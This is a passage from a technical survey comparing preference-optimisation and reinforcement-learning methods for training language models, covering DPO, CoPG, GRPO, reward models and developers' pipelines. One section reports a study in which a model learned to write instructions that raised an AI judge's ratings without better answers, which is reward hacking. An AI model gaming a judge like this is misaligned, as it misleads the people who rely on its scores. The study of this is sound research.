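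Flet-Berliac and colleagues find DPO's last place surprising. They wrongly reason that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model because they come from the reward function, and that DPO should therefore recover the reward given many rankings of the same summaries. The summary with the higher score always wins, so ranking the same pair again only repeats the label. They also point out that DPO uses only which summary is better, while CoPG uses how much better it is, and this part of their explanation is sound.

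IPO came closer to CoPG than DPO did. IPO and DPO use the same labels but different losses, so some of DPO's shortfall probably comes from its logistic loss. CoPG and IPO both use a squared loss but have different targets, so the gap between them mostly reflects the value of the score sizes. Training DPO on soft labels computed from the scores would have tested the effect of the logistic loss, because DPO would then have had the same information as CoPG.

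The comparison uses average reward instead of J, and each beta was the one that gave the highest reward. Any extra reward a method gained by moving further from the reference therefore counted in full, with no KL penalty subtracted. The test also included no on-policy method, so it can't show how much more reward PPO or RLOO would have achieved with new samples.

### A judge's ratings as the reward

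Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, used CoPG's loss with newly sampled responses to test how easily they could mislead a language model that judges other models' answers. They trained a small model to write instructions for a second model, whose weights they left unchanged. The judge rated the second model's answer from 1 to 10, and this rating was the reward for the instructions. For each question, the small model wrote two sets of instructions, and the loss fitted the gap in their implicit rewards to the gap in their ratings.

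Whole-number ratings suit CoPG quite well, because two answers will often get the same rating and CoPG can train on ties.

Average MT-Bench ratings rose for all three models that received the trained instructions, from 7.29 to 7.93 for Command R7B, from 7.83 to 8.18 for the larger Command R, and from 8.06 to 8.22 for Llama 3.1 70B. But the answers were no better. Accuracy on the mathematics and reasoning questions was 44.2% with the instructions and 45.9% without them, and human graders gave Command R7B's answers average ratings of 6.24 and 6.22. So CoPG's loss raised the reward, but the reward was a poor measure of quality.

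Alazraki and colleagues chose CoPG because it accepts arbitrary rewards, including discrete ratings. They also say it converges faster than DPO and IPO and needs less memory and tuning than PPO. They didn't run DPO or PPO on this task, so the study is evidence that CoPG's loss works with fresh samples, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning, whereas the CoPG experiment included no comparison with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 2 7B on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, using PPO, ordinary DPO, and iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses and labels them with a learned reward model. On a separate reward model that none of the methods trained on, the starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4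 judged PPO's answer better than ordinary DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, and the rest were ties.

DPO's results depended on the model it started from. On a safety dataset, a general instruction-following model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but the answers were much less helpful.

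The true reward is unknown in dialogue, but for code Xu and colleagues used test cases, giving a reward of 10 to a program that passed them all and 0 to any other. The table gives their results for Code Llama 34B on two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. The APPS figure is the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, they generated 1,000 programs per problem with the model, checked them against public tests, and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

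| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not run | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass over the CodeContests data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved nothing. DPO uses only rankings, not the sizes of scores, but that can't explain the failure because the reward takes only two values. The source of the programs is a more likely cause. Ordinary DPO was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model hadn't written. On APPS, iterative DPO used five of the model's own programs per problem, but when all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. In those pairs, a person wrote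 the chosen program and the model wrote the rejected one, so the policy can reduce the loss just by learning to tell the two styles apart. DPO can also reduce its loss while both programs become less probable and outputs outside the data become more probable. Either mechanism would fit the results, but the published numbers don't show which one occurred.

PPO beat iterative DPO only after tuning. With a small batch and none of the paper's improvements, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far below iterative DPO's 34.2%. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference that slowly followed the policy to 44.4%. Model size also mattered. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored slightly below the supervised model at every difficulty level. The comparison therefore varies the loss, the freshness of the data and the reference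 policy at the same time.

### A pass-or-fail reward asks little of a ranking

Most later experiments use mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is unusually well suited to rankings because a correct answer always scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one, so a label that identifies the correct answer also gives the size of the difference. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of every correct answer against every wrong one by e^(1/β) and leaves the odds within each group unchanged.

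If the developer pairs only correct answers with wrong ones and halves the beta in IPO's loss, the target gap for every pair becomes 1/β, which is the right value, and one policy can meet all the targets. IPO can then reach the optimum exactly, given enough coverage and an unrestricted policy. DPO with hard labels still has no finite optimum, but the only missing information is a constant that tuning can supply. Success on problems where answers are either correct or wrong is therefore weak evidence that rankings can convey an arbitrary reward.

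Rankings discard more information when scores have many levels, because a narrow win and a large one produce the same label. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, describes an offline alternative to reinforcement learning for agents that carry out long research tasks. A language model scores several attempts at each task, and the two best are matched with the two worst to make about 21,000 DPO pairs in total.

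But a more detailed reward isn't always more useful. *G3PO* (2026) compares GRPO, trained on a right-or-wrong check, with GOPO, a preference-based method trained on scores from a process reward model. That model assesses the reasoning as well as the final answer. GRPO did slightly better on school-level mathematics, and the two were close on competition problems. The reward and the method both differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

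### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

DPO can train on newly generated responses instead of a fixed dataset. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places this online preference optimisation between offline DPO and reinforcement learning, because the labels are still preferences but the responses come from the current policy or a recent version of it. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how recent that version was by changing how often they copied the trained weights into the model that generates responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, and formed each DPO pair from a random correct answer and a random wrong one.

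| Training | Updates between copies | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | never copied | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO gained roughly half as much as the other methods. The differences among the others are within the noise, as the standard errors are over a point on MATH-500 and about five points on AMC23. Copying the weights every 100 updates was apparently often enough to get the larger gain.

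The obvious reading is that DPO matches reinforcement learning once the data are fresh, and that the loss matters little. But Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference policy whenever they copied the weights in the semi-online and online DPO runs. Offline DPO and GRPO kept the original reference. With a copy after every update, the reference always equals the current policy, so h is zero at every step and DPO's usual weighting is constant. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given problem correctly. Averaged over correct and wrong answers from the policy, the direction of the DPO update is

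E[∇log π(correct)] − E[∇log π(wrong)] = ∇p / (p(1 − p))

This is the policy gradient for the success rate, rescaled by a factor that depends only on how hard the problem is. Online DPO in this experiment was therefore a form of reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the original model, and unsurprisingly it performed like GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) makes the same connection starting from GRPO, showing that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards is a contrastive loss with adaptive weights.

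When the reference model wasn't updated during training, the answers from online DPO became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried two changes to the loss, pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and adding GRPO's loss to DPO's, but neither had a substantial effect.

Their second experiment isolates the effect of freshness better, because every method kept a fixed reference. The prompts were ordinary user requests, and a public reward model scored the responses. GRPO used the scores themselves, while DPO used only the best and worst response to each prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, online DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 83.1%, compared with 75.2% for GRPO and 53.2% for offline DPO. On Arena-Hard, with the newer GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO led with 54.3%, followed by online DPO with 50.4% and offline DPO with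 38.2%.

Offline and online DPO differed only in how fresh the data was, and this had a large effect on the results. Online DPO and GRPO differed in the label, the loss and beta, and online DPO did better in three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge. Any harm from discarding the score sizes was too small to show here. However, these benchmarks don't measure the reward that the methods optimised, so a difference in that reward could have gone unnoticed.

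### How old can the data be?

Reinforcement learning can tolerate old data too, at least on mathematics. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) ran GRPO with new samples and with samples that stayed fixed for ten iterations, and both versions improved a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The two versions used the same loss family and differed mainly in how fresh the samples were. *Humanline* (2025) modified the GRPO loss and sampled up to 64 times less often, and it matched the 59.3% accuracy of fully online GRPO on MATH-500. The modification closed a gap in reward, so the choice of loss matters more as the data age.

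*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAPL, which replaces the policy-gradient loss with a regression on scores. OAPL adapts this regression from one that Brantley and colleagues designed for new samples. A frozen copy of the model generates the data and serves as the reference, and the developer replaces the copy only occasionally. OAPL thus needs no importance ratios.

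On three mathematics competitions, OAPL beat GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, even though the copy of the model that generated OAPL's training samples was up to 50 updates old, compared with at most one for GRPO. For code, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model on two fixed sets of programs the model had written, one generated before training and the other after about 400 updates. On a set of 279 programming problems, the trained model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO from the same starting point. OAPL used about 200,000 training samples, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder.

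Ritter and colleagues' comparison of OAPL with DeepCoder is probably the best evidence that a regression on scores can replace reinforcement learning on code, although it slightly favours OAPL. They reported the best of four checkpoints on the test problems and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score. The two methods also differed in their loss, the freshness of their samples and their reference model, so the result can't be attributed to the loss alone.

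It is less clear that OAPL works for the reason given in its derivation. Like Brantley and colleagues, Ritter and colleagues use a much larger beta to estimate the constant β log Z than they use in the regression. In the mathematics experiments, they tried 1 and 5 for the estimate and 0.01 and 0.001 for the regression. As with A*-PO, this makes the estimated constant too low for any policy to meet the regression's targets, so training cannot converge to the formula's optimum.

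OAPL probably works because its data come from a recent version of the same model. Immediately after each copy, the update is an ordinary policy gradient. Later, the constant is too low as a baseline and pulls the model towards the data, but the model generated those data only a short time ago.

### CoPG's squared loss against GRPO

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to providing the reinforcement-learning comparison missing from CoPG's original test. They test AGRO, an earlier method by Yunhao Tang and colleagues. AGRO is the group version of CoPG because it minimises the variance of the regularised reward among several responses to the same prompt.

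Zhang and Zhang's own method, GGPO, uses a different measure of spread:

β log(average of exp(R_β/β)) − average of R_β

where R_β is the regularised reward and the averages run over the group. Like the variance, this is zero only when all the regularised rewards are equal, so both losses have the same unrestricted optimum. They are nearly proportional when the spread is small. When it is large, GGPO puts more weight on correct answers whose probability has grown least.

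Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, eight answers per problem and a beta of 0.01. Each method made 8,000 updates, and the model generated a new set of responses after every eight. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the reference either fixed or replaced by the current policy every 160 updates.

| Method | Fixed reference | Reference replaced every 160 updates |
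|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.4% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 45.1% |
| GGPO | 33.0% | 46.6% |

With a fixed reference, the case CoPG's theorem addresses, AGRO did slightly worse than GRPO and GGPO did much worse. Replacing the reference reversed the order. Some of these settings had only one training run, but GGPO's change of nearly 14 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

The fixed-reference objective can't explain the low scores. At a beta of 0.01, its optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰. Even if the reference solved a training problem only once in a million attempts, the optimal policy would solve it almost every time. So the policies must have fallen far short of that optimum, because of the optimiser, the network's limits or poor transfer to the test problems.

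The optimiser seems the most likely cause, since replacing the reference helped without changing the network. The log-probability of a long answer can easily drift by 50 during training, which at this beta shifts its regularised reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. Much of the training then goes into evening out this drift, and replacing the reference resets the drift to zero.

Zhang and Zhang also tested the effect of data freshness separately, using each set of responses for 128 updates instead of eight. Accuracy fell from 42.6% to 39.0% for GRPO and from 45.1% to 40.9% for AGRO, while GGPO stayed at about 46.4%. Adding capped importance ratios to GRPO raised its result to 40.7%. AGRO's decline is a reason for caution about CoPG's theorem, which guarantees the same optimum for any data with full coverage but doesn't guarantee that training will get close to it.

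In the hardest test, the methods trained on one fixed file of responses, with no new samples. GGPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 33.0% to 59.8% in 240 updates and led the other methods from update 160 on. But GGPO, AGRO and the corrected version of GRPO all peaked at update 240, then got worse as their policies moved further from the responses in the file.

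## Experiments on human preferences: implicit against explicit reward models

No program can compute human approval, so the reward model in RLHF has to learn it from human comparisons. DPO can train directly on the same comparisons, so it is hard to see what the extra step could add. But RLHF often does better, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

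### Why a reward model should make no difference

Shi and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy when the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express implicitly. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with exact optimisation, this holds for any number of comparisons and any data coverage. They first prove this without a reference policy, using the policy's log-probability as the reward and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Their version with a reference policy also assumes that the network can express the best unrestricted policies. They need this assumption because they leave π_ref out of the set of rewards.

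They also argue from information theory that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it is computed from. Using the model to label new responses doesn't add any information either.

However, the theorem only establishes that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies. A large network can usually fit a finite dataset in many ways, so two training runs may end at different policies in that set. A performance gap in practice is therefore compatible with the theorem, which leaves open why RLHF tends to end at a better policy.

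### The same comparisons, with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues recreated these conditions as closely as they could with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task from several earlier experiments. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries, then trained two copies of the result on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons, one with DPO and the other as an explicit reward model.

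To keep the optimiser the same, Swamy and colleagues used DPO's loss for the second stage of RLHF too. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new preference pair. They call this online DPO, although the policy generated all the summaries in one batch before training began. The reference policy for each run was the one that had generated its samples, which for offline DPO was the fine-tuned model.

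GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, from 2026, gives these win rates, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
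| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Using a reward model gained about six points at both model sizes, from the same starting point and with the same number of gradient steps. At 1.4 billion parameters, a second pass over the human comparisons added only 2.5 points to offline DPO, while a pass over pairs labelled by the reward model added nearly ten points without new human labels.

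The controls are good but not perfect. The human comparisons use summaries from various systems, whereas the online pairs are the extremes of 25 summaries by one model. The online runs also multiplied the logits by ten before computing the loss, to match a sampling temperature of 0.1, so the same beta isn't quite equivalent online and offline.

### Regularisation, optimisation and broader data

The coverage results showed that DPO poorly controls the probability of responses outside its data, which could account for the gap. If this were the whole explanation, adding a proper KL penalty should close the gap, but HyPO adds one and still trailed PPO. Swamy and colleagues also note that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This second argument against the explanation seems weaker to the extent that DPO's loss restrains the policy mainly on the responses in its pairs. In the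 online runs, the policy was likely to produce those responses, so the same regulariser does more to restrain what it actually generates.

Another possibility is that DPO faces a harder optimisation problem. The loss and optimiser were the same in both runs, so Swamy and colleagues tested a subtler version of this idea, in which redundant examples make the solution easier to find. They compare this to a Sudoku, where extra filled-in squares help even if the puzzle already has only one answer. If this is right, adding redundant examples should improve the results. They nearly tripled the online dataset by adding posts from the fine-tuning set, but the win rate barely changed. This counts against the idea, unless the original pairs were already redundant enough that adding more could not help.

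The benefit of a reward model doesn't seem to depend on making better use of comparisons from many sources. Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrow dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced from these data.

In the same experiment, online DPO only roughly matched offline DPO when it started from the fine-tuned model. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both runs used summaries by the same model and differed mainly in the source of the labels. But because little else differed, this comparison is the study's cleanest test of the reward model, and the six-point advantage disappeared once the offline data came from the starting policy.

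The prediction that explicit reward models generalise better held. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways to score summaries: an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and the plain log-probability under a policy trained without a reference. On held-out human comparisons, the explicit model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of N summaries, and it became clearer as N grew. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why networks with the same starting weights and training data should differ even on familiar kinds of summary.

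### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, checking that a proposed route visits every city exactly once is quick, but finding such a route can take an extremely long time.

The recursion for q* gave one reason to expect such a gap here, since a policy has to account for everything that could follow each token. Large networks often seem to learn simple functions from few examples, even when they could represent much more complex ones. On this account, the reward model learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies and so needs more data.

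Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would give the same result as RLHF if its search could be limited to those policies and the network could express the optimal policy for the learned reward. They know of no direct way to impose this limit, so reinforcement learning would be a practical way to do it.

In their experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This fits the idea that a simple rule is enough to judge summaries, though it doesn't show that writing them is harder to learn than judging them.

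A better test makes judging and writing about equally hard, which should remove RLHF's advantage. Swamy and colleagues first shortened the summaries to two words, so that the policy had almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Online DPO then improved on the offline policy by at most about one percentage point.

They also made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew that could just copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement, while a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

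Both results are what the hypothesis predicts, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it wasn't given, so it may have been inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any of the hypotheses.

The gap between online and offline DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. Their hypothesis requires the gap to close with unlimited data but doesn't specify how much data that would take, so a constant gap neither supports nor refutes it.

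### How accurately the implicit reward judges

An early comparison suggested that explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference dataset at a time, then tested each reward model on held-out data from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out data, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, essentially a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, by an average of 3 points and at most 7.

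When Gemma-2B was trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, for instance, the implicit and explicit reward models both got 70.8% of comparisons from that dataset right, but on other datasets the explicit model got 64.1% right and the implicit model 59.7%. In one exception, after training on Chatbot Arena conversations, Gemma-2B's implicit reward model was about one percentage point more accurate on two of the other datasets.

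Lin and colleagues also tested whether this affects the trained policy. They started from one DPO-trained Gemma-2B model and ran two further rounds of DPO on its own responses, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to pick the best and worst of eight. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Both runs trained on fresh samples, so the difference is fairly direct evidence that the quality of the reward model matters, although it comes from a single small model.

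### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each kind of reward responds to particular words. Suppose a model is trained on a preference for "Yes" over "No". An explicit reward model computes the reward as the inner product of a learned vector u and a hidden vector for the whole response. The training step moves u towards the hidden vector for "Yes" and away from the one for "No". If "Sure" has a hidden vector similar to that of "Yes", its reward rises too.

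The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the actual tokens. If training changes only the output layer, the step raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and leaves the others unchanged, so the gap between "Sure" and "Nope" stays the same. If "Yes" was already more probable than "No", the step also increases the softmax denominator, so "Sure" loses probability even though it means the same as "Yes".

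Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed hidden vectors. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training stays at exactly 50%, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden vectors are well organised. For longer responses, the effect of training on one response is a sum over pairs of tokens. A pair of different tokens can contribute negatively if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

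This theorem fits poorly with Swamy and colleagues' account. A one-token response requires no planning, so learning to write one should be no harder than learning to judge one, yet the explicit reward model can still generalise better.

To test the mechanism, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate. That is far below the 50% in the theorem, so training all the weights evidently did more than leave the paraphrases unranked.

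They then trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback's chatbot comparisons or on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics comparisons. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
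| RewardMATH | Held-out comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was much worse when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, but it wasn't worse everywhere. After training on UltraFeedback, it was ten points better on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues don't explain. The ten-point deficit on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also conflicts with the near tie found by Lin and colleagues, who tuned the training settings for each kind of reward separately and trained the implicit one for twice as long. Those choices may account for some of the difference.

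*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports a larger gap. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, was correct for 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. But the models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence that the type of reward caused the gap.

### Does a judge have to learn to write?

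Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can judge responses accurately without becoming good at writing correct ones, even though the same network does both. The implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy can judge perfectly and still almost never produce one.

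They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, it told them apart 99.3% of the time with the implicit reward and 98.0% with an explicit one. The implicit model generated no correct routes.

The Hamiltonian experiment removes some of the support for the generation–verification explanation. Swamy and colleagues said their hypothesis predicts the lower accuracy of implicit rewards, but the experiment shows that a hard generation task doesn't have to lower it. As Razin and colleagues point out, the generation–verification gap could still explain why policies trained with RLHF produce better text, a separate question from how accurately an implicit reward ranks responses.

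*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, keeps the intuitive explanation, reporting that generating good answers is harder than telling good from bad and that a model needs more capacity to fit DPO's objective. It also attributes inefficient learning to the large vocabulary, with its long tail of rare tokens. It proposes removing the log-softmax, so that the implicit reward uses raw logits instead of log-probabilities. The paper reports that this improves the implicit reward and suggests using it in algorithms that rely on one, such as PRIME.

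Removing the log-softmax would stop "Sure" from losing reward merely because "Yes" gained probability, but it wouldn't by itself make "Sure" gain reward. Removing it also breaks the link to DPO's derivation, which needs the reward to be a ratio of probabilities. The change may therefore produce a better reward model without showing how to train a better policy.

### On-policy data as the rival explanation

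Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, credit the fresh samples instead. They trained T5 models with IPO's loss, both offline and online. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human annotators. Offline IPO trained directly on these labels. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels and then labelled the policy's new responses. Online IPO generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best result was higher on all four datasets.

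Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on them, both in their original order and shuffled. Training in the original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training in random order did little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena. The responses and labels were identical in both cases, so neither the range of responses nor the quality of the judge can explain the difference. Slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the data can be somewhat out of date.

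Offline training improved only slightly on the starting policy, even when the much better final online policy generated both responses in every pair. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

The result depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues also trained only on the winner of each pair, and training on the shuffled data then matched online training. This suggests that the order of the data matters mostly for losses that compare two responses.

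Their experiments also found that policies trained offline got better at picking the preferred response, reaching about 60% to 70% accuracy. The online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found something similar for language models used as judges. Training judges on other models' responses raised their accuracy on their own validation sets but didn't improve the policies trained with those judges.

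Swamy and colleagues reply that crediting on-policy data doesn't explain how it helps. The labels on new samples come from a model trained on the old comparisons, so they add no information about what people prefer. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the current policy.

Both points are correct, but sampling can matter without adding information about preferences. In the earlier one-parameter example, CoPG needed fresh samples to reach the best available policy, even though its scores were exact.

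The two explanations are also compatible. Tang and colleagues held the labels fixed in their shuffling test and found that the order of the data mattered, while Lin and colleagues used fresh samples throughout and found that the judge mattered. Much of a reward model's value may be that it can label fresh samples without further human annotation. A cleaner test would be to have people and a reward model label the same new samples, then train a policy on each set of labels. Swamy and colleagues came closest to this with their narrow dataset, using GPT-4o in place of people, and found no clear advantage for the reward model.

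### What changes with the task and the size of the model

Swamy and colleagues' results come from one summarisation task and fairly small models, and as of late 2026 nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests on larger ones. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the nearest recent comparison in *Ultra-DPO*. They trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and used GRPO for the reinforcement-learning step. As the DPO model moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, but its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. With RLHF, the reward model's score and the win rate both rose throughout the run.

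This supports Tang and colleagues on the difference between judging and writing. But before its decline, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same KL divergence, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues generally found. A plausible reason is that human labels are more accurate than a reward model's, and that this matters most while the policy's responses still resemble those in the dataset.

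He and colleagues also propose a method, Ultra-DPO, that uses fresh samples without a separate reward model. It adds a term to DPO in which the implicit reward scores the policy's own responses, and they report that it beats DPO, PPO and GRPO. The gradient of this term is proportional to the gradient of

(β₁ − β₂) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β₁ is DPO's beta and β₂ is the weight of the new KL penalty. If β₂ is larger, the term is a penalty like HyPO's. If β₁ is larger, it rewards the policy for moving further from the reference. Either way, the new samples bring in no outside judgement, so any improvement has to come from changing how far the policy moves.

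Scale may matter more for some tasks than for others. *Aletheia* (2026) compared methods for training models of several sizes to judge code. GRPO's lead over offline DPO in picking the best of several programs shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. These figures may not carry over to human preferences, because the models were trained to judge code rather than to write responses that people like. Tang and colleagues saw the gap narrow much more slowly on human preferences.

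## What developers' published training methods show

Developers train released models at a scale that few controlled experiments reach, and each model has to do many things at once. Their reports can show that a method works under those conditions, and for which rewards, but rarely that it was the best choice, because developers seldom rerun a whole pipeline with one stage changed. Cost, existing software and habit also influence which methods they use. *K2-Think* (2025), for example, describes a reasoning model that went from supervised training straight to GRPO on about 92,000 problems with checkable answers, and lists lower cost and complexity than RLHF among the advantages of this approach.

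The detailed reports also come from developers who release their models' weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much less about how they train their strongest models. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but still ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Five reports give enough detail for a comparison: Cohere's report on Command A, Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) from the non-profit institute Ai2, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All five pipelines start with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the stages that follow.

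| Report | Later stages | Rewards or labels | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Preference losses and CoPG for separate experts, merging, then SRPO alternating with CoPG | Preferences, unit tests, a reward model | Stored data, then new samples |
| *Kimi K2* | One joint stage with a squared loss | Automatic checks and the model's own judgements | The previous policy |
| *Olmo 3* | DPO, then a variant of GRPO | Which model wrote the response, then checks and a judge's ratings | Other models, then new samples |
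| *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* | DPO with a second loss, then four reinforcement-learning stages | Right-or-wrong labels in the DPO stage | Stored data in the DPO stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO for separate specialists, then distillation into one model | Rewards for each domain, then the specialists' probabilities | New samples |

### A score-based loss in a released model

Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for business customers, is the clearest case of CoPG being used in a released product. Cohere trained six expert models, for areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and merged them by averaging their weights. Cohere used CoPG wherever it optimised a numerical reward.

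The code expert learned from a fixed set of scored programs. The reward was the fraction of unit tests a program passed, with at least four tests per program, or −1 if the response contained no valid code. Ranking the programs would discard how far apart their scores were. The same stage also used preference pairs to teach coding style, documentation and formatting.

Cohere needed extra measures to keep CoPG training stable. It started from a merged model because training from a single expert was less stable, mixed in supervised training on high-quality code, and averaged the final weights with those from before the stage. These measures keep the policy near good behaviour, which is useful when a fixed dataset can't correct it. They also mean that the expert wasn't trained towards exactly the π* of CoPG's theorem.

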